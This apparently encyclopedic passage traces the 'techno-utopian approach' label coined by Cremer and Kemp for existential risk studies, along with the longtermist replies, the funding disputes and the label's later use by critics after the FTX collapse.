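# The "techno-utopian approach" label and its influence on critiques of longtermism

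## What Cremer and Kemp meant by the "techno-utopian approach" (2020–2021)

The "techno-utopian approach" (TUA) is a critical name for the founding outlook of existential risk studies, the academic field that examines the causes, ethics and prevention of human extinction and global catastrophe. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the outlook this name in *Democratising Risk* (2021) and described it as a blend of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Longtermists hold that making the distant future go better should be among our most important moral aims today. Critics of longtermism later took up the label, while defenders of existential risk studies denied that the field rests on one contested set of values.

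The field formed around a few texts, starting with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002), which defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His "Astronomical Waste" (2003) dealt with what is lost by delaying technological development. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) redefined an existential risk as one that threatens such life with either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom tied that potential to technological maturity, meaning capabilities that give close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord then brought the subject to a wide readership with *The Precipice* (2020), which defines existential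 risk more loosely as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential".

Cremer and Kemp both worked in this field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom had founded in 2005, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They are equal authors, listed alphabetically. They posted the paper on SSRN, an online archive for working papers, on 28 December 2021. Its publication caused a separate dispute, and a book version followed in 2024.

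### Where the wording came from

S. J. Beard and Phil (now Émile) Torres had used the term "techno-utopian" a year earlier in *Ripples on the great sea of life* (2020), which divided the field's history into three "waves". They traced the first to an "explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview". The second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and is a main source of the field's money and researchers. The third came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. In the book version, Beard and Torres (2024) add that the first wave's commitments to transhumanism and total utilitarianism "are not widely shared", which they think narrowed its research and put off outsiders.

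Cremer and Kemp cite the 2020 history for its account of how the field began. They also point to "The Californian Ideology", a 1995 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron on the techno-utopian ideas of Silicon Valley during the technology boom. That ideology combined neoliberal economics with technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along its own inevitable path. Cremer and Kemp assert that the techno-utopian approach resembles this ideology, but they do not trace any influence. The resemblance is only partial, because they discuss determinism when criticizing the approach's methods but do not include free-market economics among its three pillars.

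The 2021 paper added a definition and criticized a wider group. Beard and Torres had distinguished the transhumanism of Bostrom's early papers from the longtermism of the effective altruists, who, they wrote in the later version, have no prior commitment to transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp combined the two into a single paradigm, which turned a description of how some philosophers thought in 2002 into a criticism of the field in 2021. They included Ord's book and, among the funders, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose writing they thought "strongly echoes" the approach.

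### Three pillars and three claims

Transhumanists think it is valuable to use technology to explore enhanced or posthuman ways of living. The resulting beings might be modified humans, cyborgs or digital minds, with longer lives and greater capacities for thought and pleasure. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom says that permanently preventing such a transformation may itself be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the techno-utopian approach protects present humans largely so that they can give rise to something more valuable.

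Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being. It counts the creation of additional happy people as a gain, so the number of future people matters enormously. Beard and Torres retell a calculation from "Astronomical Waste". If the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10^13 stars, and the surroundings of an average star could support 10^10 people, then 10^23 people could live there in each century. If our descendants turned planets into computers and ran simulated minds on them, the figure would rise to 10^38.

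Strong longtermism is the view that, in many important choices, the best option is the one with the best expected effects on the far future. Here, "expected" means that one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes only a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^54 years of life, which gives 10^52 expected years. Cutting the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, is then worth 10^32 years, compared with 10^11 for saving a billion people who would each live another century.

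Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as three claims that rest on these pillars. The first is that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, chiefly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling. The second is that failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe, even if that requires exceptional actions.

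Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", an abstraction that real cases match to varying degrees, and do not say that everyone in the field believes all of it. They compare it to capitalism, a word used for countries with quite different economies. They say the most widely read works share "a significant number" of its elements, and each criticism applies only to works that rely on the element in question. This makes the label hard to refute by counterexample. Ord, for instance, offers reasons to care about existential risk that don't depend on utilitarianism, such as obligations between generations and the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp reply that these are reasons to fear extinction but do not establish strong longtermism, whose non-utilitarian case they call weak "for now". Because the label is so loose, it is also unclear how many elements a work must share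 for it to apply.

### The charge of an unrepresentative view

Cremer and Kemp believe that few people alive accept this combination. For utilitarianism, they cite a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and fewer still are total utilitarians. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which received 760 responses. Of the respondents, 90% were male, and the median age was in the early thirties.

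This is weak evidence for a claim about humanity. Philosophers don't represent the public, and since they agree on no moral theory, whichever theory a field adopted would probably be a minority view among them. The transhumanist survey records who joined an association, not how many people outside it would accept its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows that number. They also cite two psychological studies, by Lucius Caviola and colleagues and by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that people's support for the belief that possible future lives matter as much as existing ones depends on context and on the wording of the question. Their conclusion that the whole package is "likely a rare view" is a reasonable guess, because a person has to accept all three pillars to hold it and each looks uncommon, but no survey they cite measured how common it is.

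Cremer and Kemp argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is correct, it is dangerous to let one uncommon theory determine which threats to humanity count and what to do about them. They write that the techno-utopian approach's representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They add that the field already has power. A report by the UN Secretary-General had used the term "existential risk", the British prime minister Boris Johnson had referred to Ord, and most researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area with the support of very rich donors. Cremer's own institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy.

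Some of the philosophers Cremer and Kemp criticise had written at length about moral uncertainty, or not knowing which moral theory is right. Cremer and Kemp welcome this work but doubt that it solves the problem. One method weights the values each theory assigns by one's confidence in that theory, then adds them up. When the stakes include vast future populations, total utilitarianism tends to outweigh its rivals even if one has little confidence in it, because the values it assigns are so much larger.

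### Why "potential" did not settle the matter

Ord's definition seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't mention technology. He defines potential as the whole set of futures open to humanity, and "humanity" includes any new moral agents we give rise to, as the research organisation Convergence Analysis notes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Ord argues that we should first reduce existential risk to a low level, which he calls existential security, and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with our potential.

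Cremer and Kemp object that Ord's examples reintroduce a particular view of what is valuable. His last chapter dwells on spreading through space and on transhuman possibilities. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, although someone who values virtue, freedom or equality most might not find it abhorrent. These examples are better evidence of what Ord emphasizes than of a creed he holds. In the introduction to *The Precipice*, he looks forward to exploring "billions of worlds", but also to the end of "disease, poverty and injustice", which is a widely shared ambition.

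The objection about sequence is harder to answer. To know whether we have reached existential security, we must know which outcomes would destroy our potential, and that requires some idea of what the potential is. Yet the Long Reflection, which is supposed to supply that idea, comes after existential security. Cremer and Kemp consider the obvious reply that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would remove nearly every good option. They accept this reply for extinction but think it fails for dystopias, because identifying a dystopia requires a view of what is good, and people with different views will want to run different risks. For example, a transhumanist may see slowing technology down as a danger, while someone else sees it as a precaution. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because its values are explicit and a reader can discount them.

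Cremer and Kemp therefore proposed dividing the subject into four fields. "Extinction ethics" would ask how bad human extinction would be, and why. "Existential ethics" would compare different kinds of society and different long-term futures. The study of catastrophic risks and the study of extinction risks would examine causes and probabilities, using scientific methods as far as possible. The division would also clear up a common mistake by journalists, who had reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century as a chance of extinction, which is a narrower category.

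Extinction is a less neutral topic than this suggests. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that theories that sum up well-being easily imply that early extinction would be very bad, while theories concerned only with the well-being of people who will exist anyway imply this much less clearly. Greaves also finds definitions based on extinction too narrow, because they leave out a permanent world tyranny or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Cremer and Kemp do include such cases in existential ethics, where they suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories would reject.

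### Method, remedies and proposals

Much of the paper criticises the field's methods. Cremer and Kemp complain that it studies hazards one at a time, whereas climate scientists also examine vulnerability, exposure and the risks of the response itself. They also object that it separates existential from lesser catastrophes more sharply than current knowledge allows, and multiplies huge values by probabilities that are little more than guesses. In their account, the field's leading writers see technological progress as nearly unstoppable, so they recommend developing protective technologies before dangerous ones and seldom consider bans, even though a 1976 treaty seems to have curbed research on weather modification as a weapon. Cremer and Kemp also warn that some remedies could themselves be disasters. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) discusses worldwide real-time surveillance,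 with wearable "freedom tags" that record what each citizen does. They anticipate the defence that this is a thought experiment, and answer that Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. They fear that autocrats could borrow the reasoning, though they do not accuse most adherents of wanting tyranny, and they compare this to how the nuclear threat was used in the United States to justify giving one person the power to launch nuclear weapons.

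Cremer and Kemp propose fairly modest changes to research, asking the field to separate the ethics from the science, state its moral and empirical assumptions openly, and learn from disaster studies and climate science. More ambitiously, they want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on the field's policy recommendations, and ordinary people, who would bear the risks, to approve them. They expect this to improve judgement as well as fairness, citing models in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals.

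### Three futures under three definitions

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the practical effect of the definitions. In the first, a nuclear war kills every human being. In the second, humanity lives sustainably and equally for a billion years without major technical progress. In the third, a catastrophe kills 10% of people, about 800 million today, and the world then fully recovers.

| Future | Bostrom's 2013 definition | Ord's definition | Extinction only |
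|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Counts |
| A billion sustainable, equal years without major technical progress | Existential catastrophe, if the plateau is permanent | Depends on whether other futures stay open, and on what has value | Does not count |
| 10% of people die, then full recovery | Not existential | Not existential, though it may raise the risk of something worse | Does not count |

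The war is a catastrophe on all of these views, but if the world fully recovers, it is not an existential catastrophe on any of them. Bostrom called this kind of event "endurable" in a 2002 paper, where he also likened history's worst disasters to "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He warned in the same paper that endurable does not mean acceptable. Cremer and Kemp object that this classification depends entirely on assuming "full recovery", because nobody watching 800 million people die could know that recovery would follow.

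The two definitions can give different results for the long plateau. Bostrom's 2013 paper lists permanent stagnation short of technological maturity as a type of existential catastrophe, even if the people are content. Under Ord's definition, the inhabitants' potential would be intact if they could resume technical progress whenever they liked. If they could not, the plateau might be what Ord calls an "unrecoverable dystopia", a civilisation locked into a form with "little or no value". Ord gives the complete renunciation of technological progress as an example of a dystopia that people might choose for themselves. Applying his definition here requires a separate moral judgement about whether a billion years of equality would have little value.

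Cremer and Kemp say that Bostrom's definition equates this future with nuclear extinction, and that most people would find that equivalence hard to accept. They are plausibly right about most people, but they overstate what the definition implies. It puts both outcomes in the same category, which doesn't make them equally bad. A total utilitarian would see an immense difference between a billion years of good lives and none.

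## The first replies from effective altruists and longtermists (December 2021–2022)

Cremer and Kemp announced their paper with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Cremer, who wrote the post, said the paper was on its 28th version. Some 20 people had reviewed it, including about ten whom she and Kemp had approached expecting scepticism. Many reviewers had argued carefully and improved the paper. Others had accused Cremer and Kemp of lacking academic rigour or having bad intentions, and Cremer found that the more strongly reviewers identified with effective altruism, the worse they reacted.

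Some reviewers had said that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or was not dominant if it did. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders who shared the approach. These reviewers, often senior scholars, told her privately that criticising effective altruism's central figures would cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. They may simply have feared that donors would resent criticism of thinkers they admired, which would not contradict their denial that the approach existed.

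### What the funders answered

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, replied that he was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper. He was sorry that people had discouraged its publication, and offered to fund "red team" work (deliberate attempts to find faults) on effective altruism and longtermism. One grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy was glad the paper was out and wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, also wanted to pay for critiques.

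Cremer largely accepted this. She had seen no good evidence that Open Philanthropy punished critics, and her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. She worried that people lower down, who influenced junior researchers' jobs and grants, believed in the threat and acted on it. Assurances from senior people don't settle whether that happened. A commenter called Lukas at first found the story hard to believe, thinking that only "cartoon villains" would say such a thing. After a call with Cremer, Lukas accepted her second-hand account that some people with a track record in longtermist research had discouraged publication because of funding.

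The fear was probably exaggerated. A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy pointed out that Cremer's institute had received regular grants from it. The commenter could find no sign that Open Philanthropy had funded Kemp's centre since 2015, so there was little for it to withdraw.

The post ended with demands that went well beyond the paper, including breaking up the big funding bodies and protecting whistle-blowers. One commenter noted that only governments and the funders had the legal power to break up those bodies, and that the funders were unlikely to hand their money to people with different values. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, later wrote that she had met MacAskill and sent him concrete steps for testing decentralised funding. By her account, he said he was busy and would forward them to his team, and she never heard back.

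### Did the approach exist?

Commenters disagreed about this as much as the reviewers had. Rubi, one of the paper's sharpest critics, thought its description of the approach was accurate. An anonymous supporter called the approach "hegemonic". Another commenter agreed that most authors in the field held some version of these beliefs, but thought most recent work on longtermism did not rely on them.

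That last distinction limits how much of the field the paper's criticisms apply to. A total utilitarian can write a study of pandemic preparedness that is just as useful to someone who has never heard of total utilitarianism. One researcher, who had come from healthcare safety and public health and had spent five or six years in the field, was surprised to see the approach described as its paradigm. This researcher saw extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risk. Another commenter said that many longtermists care mainly about preventing suffering, a group the paper had not explicitly addressed. The thread shows that people could work on the same risks without accepting the three pillars, but it can't show how common such views were, because people who answer a forum post are not a representative sample of the field.

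### Similar priorities from different values

A commenter who made grant recommendations argued that the choice of values mattered less than Cremer and Kemp supposed. People with quite different outlooks would reach similar conclusions if they believed that the future holds substantially more value than the present and that we have a duty to safeguard it. The commenter gave the example of someone who rejects transhumanism, wants 8 billion unmodified humans to keep living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and values future generations at 1% of the present one. The commenter thought this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian for many practical purposes.

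A simple calculation supports this for large risks. If people live for 80 years and 8 billion are alive at a time, 100,000 years contains 1,250 lifetimes and 10 trillion lives. Weighted at 1%, those lives count for as much as 100 billion present lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 1 billion weighted future lives, plus an expected 80 million lives among people alive now. The 80 million alone would justify a large effort, and counting the future lives gives this person reason to make one more than ten times larger.

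The two outlooks lead to different conclusions when the probabilities are tiny. In Bostrom's 2013 calculation, reducing the risk by 10^-20 was worth 10^32 years of life. For the person in the example, the weighted future comes to 8 × 10^12 years, so the same reduction is worth about two and a half seconds. The outlooks also differ on a technological plateau. This person hopes for a hundred thousand years of unmodified life on Earth, whereas Bostrom's definition makes a permanent plateau an existential catastrophe. People with either outlook would pay to prevent a deadly pandemic, but they could easily disagree over whether to halt a technology that might one day produce posthumans.

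The example also depends on weighting all lives equally, so that a life 90,000 years from now counts as much as one in the next century. With a discount of 1% a year, the 10 trillion lives would count for only about 10 billion, not much more than today's population. Another commenter observed that rights-based ethical theories often do not allow adding up small benefits across many people. Under such a theory, preventing extinction could still be good without deserving the priority that effective altruists give it. The convergence therefore covers fewer outlooks than the example suggests, and it is strongest for risks that are already large.

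### Should each outlook specialise?

Another commenter questioned whether an unrepresentative field was a problem. The commenter suggested that, under moral uncertainty, people with each outlook might do best by their own standards if they had extra influence over the matters they care about most. Longtermists care far more than other people about existential risk studies, a tiny field, while people with other outlooks dominate the many areas of life where longtermists are scarce. The commenter compared this to a division of labour that benefits everyone.

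Another commenter in the same thread replied that existential risk research can lead to policies that affect everyone. If total utilitarians seriously pursued worldwide surveillance, the commenter argued, people with other values could lose a great deal, and it would be unfair to let one outlook lead that debate. The first commenter answered that dominating a small research field differs from dominating politics, because modern democracies consult many groups before making large changes.

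This answer is reasonable for legislation but weaker for decisions that need no vote, such as which risks donors pay people to study. Those decisions later affect what experts tell politicians. The comparison with a division of labour also assumes that people with other outlooks have agreed to it, or would if asked. Most people have a strong interest in whether humanity survives, even if they never think about the research. The commenter conceded that the case for specialisation depends partly on how far one accepts longtermism, and that nobody can fully decide how much influence a view should have without asking whether it is right. Cremer and Kemp had tried to avoid the question of whether longtermism is right.

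### Who speaks for future people?

The same commenter argued that views that put people alive today first are themselves undemocratic, because those people already hold all the political power and future generations are left without a voice. The commenter compared calling a field undemocratic because longtermists are over-represented in it to calling Reconstruction undemocratic. After the American Civil War, the Union imposed military governments on the defeated Southern states to protect the rights of African Americans. On this argument, bypassing local majorities was less undemocratic than the alternative.

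The comparison fails in an important way. African Americans in the South were alive and could say what they wanted, and Reconstruction gave many of them the vote. Future people can't be consulted, so somebody has to guess their interests, and a transhumanist will guess differently from someone who wants human life to stay much as it is. Total utilitarians and their opponents also disagree about whether people who never come into existence lose anything. The argument is a good reason to give future generations some representation, but it leaves open who should represent them.

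Rubi's narrower objection is harder to dismiss. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens to deliberate on the field's recommendations, but did not discuss how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Another commenter doubted that a view becomes suspect because few people hold it, since early opponents of slavery and advocates of women's rights were also in the minority. A third replied that small groups should still study how similar groups have gone wrong. This is sensible, and they can do it without treating the majority as an authority on ethics.

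### The word "utopian"

The commenter who defended specialisation refused to use the label, because "utopian" is derogatory and misleading about how optimistic these researchers are. Many of them are gloomy. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six.

But Cremer and Kemp were describing what the approach's adherents think the future could contain, not how likely they think it is. Someone can believe that technology might create an immensely valuable future and also that it will probably kill us first. The two beliefs reinforce each other, since the loss is greater if the future could have been wonderful. The complaint about tone is stronger. In everyday English, a utopian is a naive dreamer, and Cremer and Kemp did not need an insult to name what they called an ideal type. Cremer insisted in the post that she and Kemp did not hate longtermism, utilitarianism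 or transhumanism, and agreed with some facets of each.

People also began using the word outside its definition almost immediately. In the same thread, one commenter suggested that it was "techno-utopian" to expect new technology to solve climate change more easily than global coordination could. The opponent replied that even in 2020, when the pandemic confined billions of people to their homes, emissions fell only to their 2011 level, so reaching zero without better technology would be extraordinarily painful. Neither position involved total utilitarianism or posthuman lives, and the commenter used the word to mean confidence in technology generally.

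### Assertion and omission

Rubi thought the paper "poorly argued", mainly because it tried to cover too much. In Rubi's view, it often claimed there was a case against the approach, added a citation or two, and left out its proponents' answers. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, the policy of prioritising protective technologies. The authors had called it unclear why this was better than outright bans. Rubi found it hard to believe that none of the 20 reviewers had offered a reason.

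Cremer replied that the paper resembled a research agenda, in which she and Kemp pointed out unanswered questions rather than trying to refute the approach. They knew of arguments for differential development but thought the idea lacked the peer-reviewed evidence that a central policy should have. She added that expecting them to answer every possible objection would hold them to a higher standard than anyone applied to the field's main texts. Rubi answered that pointing out mistaken assumptions is a way of arguing against something, and that Cremer and Kemp needed to address only the most obvious objections. Rubi's argument is stronger, because readers can't tell whether a question is open if they don't see the existing answers.

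Other commenters found similar gaps. John Halstead discussed how tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs can dominate any calculation of expected value. He wrote that proponents of the approach, such as Bostrom, had been the first to raise this problem in the academic literature and were doing most of the work on it. Ignoring very small probabilities creates its own problems, since it could mean disregarding the chance that a single vote decides an election, which is less than one in 10 million in most American states. Another commenter listed writings from 2008 onwards in which people in and around the movement had warned against fanaticism and against violating common-sense morality.

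The most damaging comment was about two of the paper's citations. Cremer and Kemp had written that democracies make war less likely, but the research they cited supports only the claim that democracies seldom fight each other. According to Greg Cashman's review of the evidence, most studies find either no link between democracy and a country's general tendency to go to war or an "exceedingly weak" one. The paper also gave the 1976 weather-modification treaty as an example of a successful ban, but the source it cited described serious technical obstacles too, so the research might have stalled without any treaty. Both points weaken the case for the alternatives Cremer and Kemp proposed, though they don't affect the definition of the techno-utopian approach.

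Several of these critics conceded a good deal. The commenter who had checked the citations was persuaded that researchers should separate extinction from other existential risks. The critic who made the convergence argument agreed that "existential risk" is ambiguous and hard to study formally, and decided to put less weight on the idea that technological progress is inevitable. The defender of specialisation found it clarifying that the field's scope depends on ethical assumptions. The researcher from public health admitted mistaking Ord's one-in-six estimate for the chance of extinction. However, one sympathetic reader doubted that fixing the terms was critical to solving the field's main problems.

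### The parallel dispute over Torres

Torres published "Against Longtermism" in the online magazine *Aeon* in October 2021, two months before Cremer and Kemp's paper. The essay attacked longtermism as a dangerous doctrine about fulfilling humanity's potential through advanced technology and expansion into space. "Remarks about longtermism", an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Torres had mistaken one techno-utopian strand for longtermism as a whole. Because Torres's essay came before the paper, this was a parallel dispute rather than an effect of the label.

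Cremer agreed with the distinction. She wrote in the thread that she and Kemp were both longtermists, though probably "not the techno utopian kind", and that concern for future generations is a much older idea. But she thought that most longtermists in practice worked firmly within the techno-utopian approach. If she is right, Torres's criticism applies to most of the movement but still fails as an objection to longtermism itself.

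The two critiques shared some history. Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, explained that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft and invited her to work on it in December 2020. She thought its tone and content needed major rewriting. Torres then published large parts of it separately as a short book, and the three decided to part ways. Cremer and Kemp cited the book where they drew on it. Cremer wanted to start a discussion within effective altruism, whereas she believed Torres wanted to turn outsiders against it. She also admitted that Torres's reputation in the movement was one reason for not sharing authorship, because she feared the name would lead readers to dismiss the arguments. Some commenters thought she should have disclosed this in the original post. She replied that the reviewers she had complained about knew nothing of the early draft, and that the paper was entirely different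 by then.

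## How critics took up the label (2022–2024)

After 2021, some critics adopted the name "techno-utopian approach" from *Democratising Risk* and credited Cremer and Kemp. Others cited the paper for its arguments about security and inequality but left out the name. Still others called longtermists "techno-utopian" in the ordinary sense. Writers had applied that word to Silicon Valley since the 1990s, so its use is not evidence that these critics had read the paper.

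The people who most clearly adopted the label were already close to the field, and most did so after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and his arrest made many people in the movement more willing to listen to its critics.

### From a set of values to an "orthodoxy"

On 17 January 2023, about ten effective altruists anonymously posted *Doing EA Better*, an essay of over 20,000 words, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of them worked on existential risk. They had written most of the essay before FTX failed. They used the label and credited it to Cremer and Kemp.

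The anonymous writers mainly criticized the phrase "value-aligned", which people in the movement use for suitable colleagues and grant recipients. The phrase ought to mean that someone wants to do the most good possible, but they thought that in practice it meant accepting a package of views they called "EA orthodoxy". This included longtermism, utilitarianism, the habit of attaching personal probabilities to beliefs, a formula for ranking problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the techno-utopian approach. They pointed out that a person can want to do the most good without accepting any of these.

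Cremer and Kemp had defined the approach by its three pillars and then criticised the methods its adherents used. The anonymous writers changed the label's meaning by making those methods part of the definition. For them, the approach includes dividing danger into separate risks, estimating the probability that each will cause an existential catastrophe by a certain date, and working on each in isolation, usually by technical means.

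Under this wider definition, an epidemiologist who estimates the chance of an engineered pandemic is doing partly techno-utopian work, even if she rejects all three pillars. A total utilitarian who studies how disasters set each other off shares the approach's values but not its method. Cremer and Kemp wanted to show that unusual values were distorting the science, but a definition that includes both the values and the method makes it harder to ask whether one causes the other.

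The complaint about method has some independent merit. Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, from people's vulnerability to it, which depends on things like housing, warnings and food supplies. According to the anonymous writers, these researchers stopped organising their work around hazards decades ago, because reducing vulnerability protects people from many hazards, including ones nobody foresaw. Stored food, for instance, would help after a nuclear war or a huge eruption, though not much after the impact of an asteroid large enough to kill nearly everyone. The writers accept that working on a single hazard is sometimes best, but they want researchers to establish this by detailed assessment instead of assuming it.

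They also believed, without citing a survey, that a large proportion of catastrophic risk researchers, perhaps a sizeable majority, rejected the main funders' priorities or methods. If they were right, the approach dominated the field's funding more than its researchers' opinions. In the discussion that followed, they wrote that effective altruists almost exclusively funded existential risk projects that fitted the approach. This claim differs from Cremer and Kemp's, which relied mainly on famous papers and popular books, and should be easier to test because one can count grants.

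The writers used FTX as an example of what they thought the movement had missed. They quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who observed that hardly anyone at FTX's charitable fund had foreseen the "existential risk" to the fund itself, and so doubted their ability to foresee larger dangers. A critic replied in the comments that effective altruists had plainly mismanaged their relationship with a donor, but that this had no bearing on their estimates of extinction risk, and that the argument relied on two different meanings of "existential risk". The critic was mostly right, because spotting fraud at a company takes different knowledge from judging the danger of a virus. The collapse is better evidence for another of the essay's arguments, that the movement depended on too few donors.

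The same critic made a simpler point about orthodoxy, that hiring people who agree with the techno-utopian approach is reasonable if the approach is correct. The anonymous writers' best answer was that groups of similar people tend to miss their own mistakes, so even a correct view benefits from dissenters. This answer supports funding critics of the approach without giving a reason to think it false.

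### Cremer's version for general readers

The host of the interview podcast Critiques of EA released a two-hour conversation with Cremer and Kemp on 2 February 2023. In the announcement, *New EA Podcast*, the host said the project had begun before FTX collapsed and worried about "kicking EA while it's down". The episode's description gives the label in full and includes the charges that the approach is unrepresentative and may make catastrophes more likely. The conversation also covered how effective altruists could spread decisions among more people, so listeners encountered the label alongside a programme of institutional reform.

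A few days earlier, Cremer had summarised the paper for a much wider audience in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay for the news site Vox. In that summary, she omits the label and the three pillars. She writes instead that people in other places and times might not share the idea of a good future "as envisioned in Silicon Valley". She adds that people reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, and that a fair procedure should settle these disagreements.

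The new wording is easier to understand, but a Vox reader would more naturally picture technology executives as its target. In the paper, Cremer and Kemp compared the approach with Silicon Valley's ideology, but the thinkers they criticised most were philosophers in Oxford.

Cremer blamed the movement's institutions for FTX, because they let a few people take large risks on behalf of everyone else. She wrote that neither longtermism nor enthusiasm for utilitarianism was the root of the movement's miscalculations, but she thought longtermism made errors harder to notice. Someone who pays for mosquito nets can find out whether fewer people caught malaria, but someone who tries to help people 300 years from now will never learn whether it worked.

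She also described a draft document leaked to her in 2019 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body. It set out a system for scoring conference attendees by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Attendees could earn points for an IQ above 120. People working on global poverty or climate change received low scores, while those working on artificial intelligence or at effective altruist organisations received the highest. The system's creator told her that staff had eventually discarded it. The draft shows that some leaders considered ranking newcomers partly by whether they shared the movement's priorities, though it doesn't show that anybody lost a job or a grant because of it.

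Cremer believed that two of the reforms she had proposed to MacAskill in February 2022, incentives for whistle-blowers and democratic control of grants, would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried. This is plausible, because organisations might have relied less on his money if people had felt freer to share their doubts about him. It is less plausible that a vote on how to spend donations would have uncovered fraud inside a private company.

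Some of the press attention went to Cremer herself. The magazine feature *The good delusion* (2022), which appeared days after FTX collapsed, opens with her childhood on a farm near Marburg in Germany and a 2017 article about her conversion to effective altruism. She was useful to journalists because she had belonged to the movement and warned about it before the scandal.

### What changed in the 2024 version

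Cremer and Kemp republished the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in September 2024. Its passages on elites repeat the 2021 version almost word for word. Both versions use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. By this definition, existential risk studies is elitist because of who works in it. Both versions add that the field's rich donors often hold advisory positions in it.

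A new summary at the front goes further, calling the approach undemocratic because of "its alignment with the interests of elites who are also contributing to existential risk". The chapter offers little evidence that the approach benefits these elites. Rich donors and similar ideas show that the field has access to powerful people, but not that its recommendations benefit them. The closest support in the main text is a passage on surveillance, where Cremer and Kemp observe that armed forces, technology firms and powerful states often create the worst hazards and would also run any global surveillance system. This is a good reason not to give them such a system, but it covers only one proposal.

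*Doing EA Better* had made a similar charge in 2023, that the movement's priorities matched the interests of technology billionaires "suspiciously well". A critic in the comments replied that most effective altruists would like to slow or stop progress in AI and virology, which would cost investors in both industries money. Whether the movement's priorities suit investors depends on the policy. Cremer and Kemp point out that in *The Precipice* Ord recommends research on making advanced AI safe, not a delay or a halt. An investor in AI could support that research but would have good reason to oppose a halt.

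The summary also says that the approach "currently" dominates the field, while the introduction still calls it "historically dominant", as does the publisher's abstract for Cremer and Kemp's chapter. Cremer and Kemp counted citations in May 2021 and grants in December 2021, and did not update either count for the book. They found 1,046 citations for Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013, against 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework. They call this comparison imperfect, and it is, because Bostrom's papers were five and sixteen years older and some of the people citing them were critics. The numbers are much better evidence that Bostrom shaped the field than that his outlook still dominated it in 2024.

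Cremer and Kemp also revised their description of "existential ethics", one of the four fields they had proposed. In 2021 they tied it to human potential, in the deep future and today. In 2024 they wrote that it should also examine "how societies should be structured in the present". The addition brings the proposal closer to ordinary political philosophy and makes it less dependent on caring about the distant future.

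### The label and the history of the field

Noah Taylor's *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies* (2023) treats techno-utopianism as a stage in the field's history. Taylor describes a first wave of researchers who hoped that artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would lead humanity into a posthuman state. Taylor takes the division into waves from Beard and Torres, who had already called the first wave techno-utopian in 2020, so Taylor's use of the idea is not evidence of influence from Cremer and Kemp.

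Volunteer editors of an online encyclopedia have since combined the label with technological utopianism, the much older hope that technology will create an ideal society. Their article on existential risk studies links the field's first wave to technological utopianism and reports that later scholars criticised the field's theoretical core as the "techno-utopian approach". The editors credit Cremer and Kemp, list the three pillars, and repeat the three claims, but they also explain the name as a reference to technological utopianism in general. Someone who expects automation to end poverty shares the older hope without having any view about posthumans or the sum of well-being.

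The article makes the label look like an accepted part of the field's history. But the editors rely on Cremer and Kemp for the claim that the approach was historically dominant, so their article gives no independent support for that claim.

### The security argument without the label

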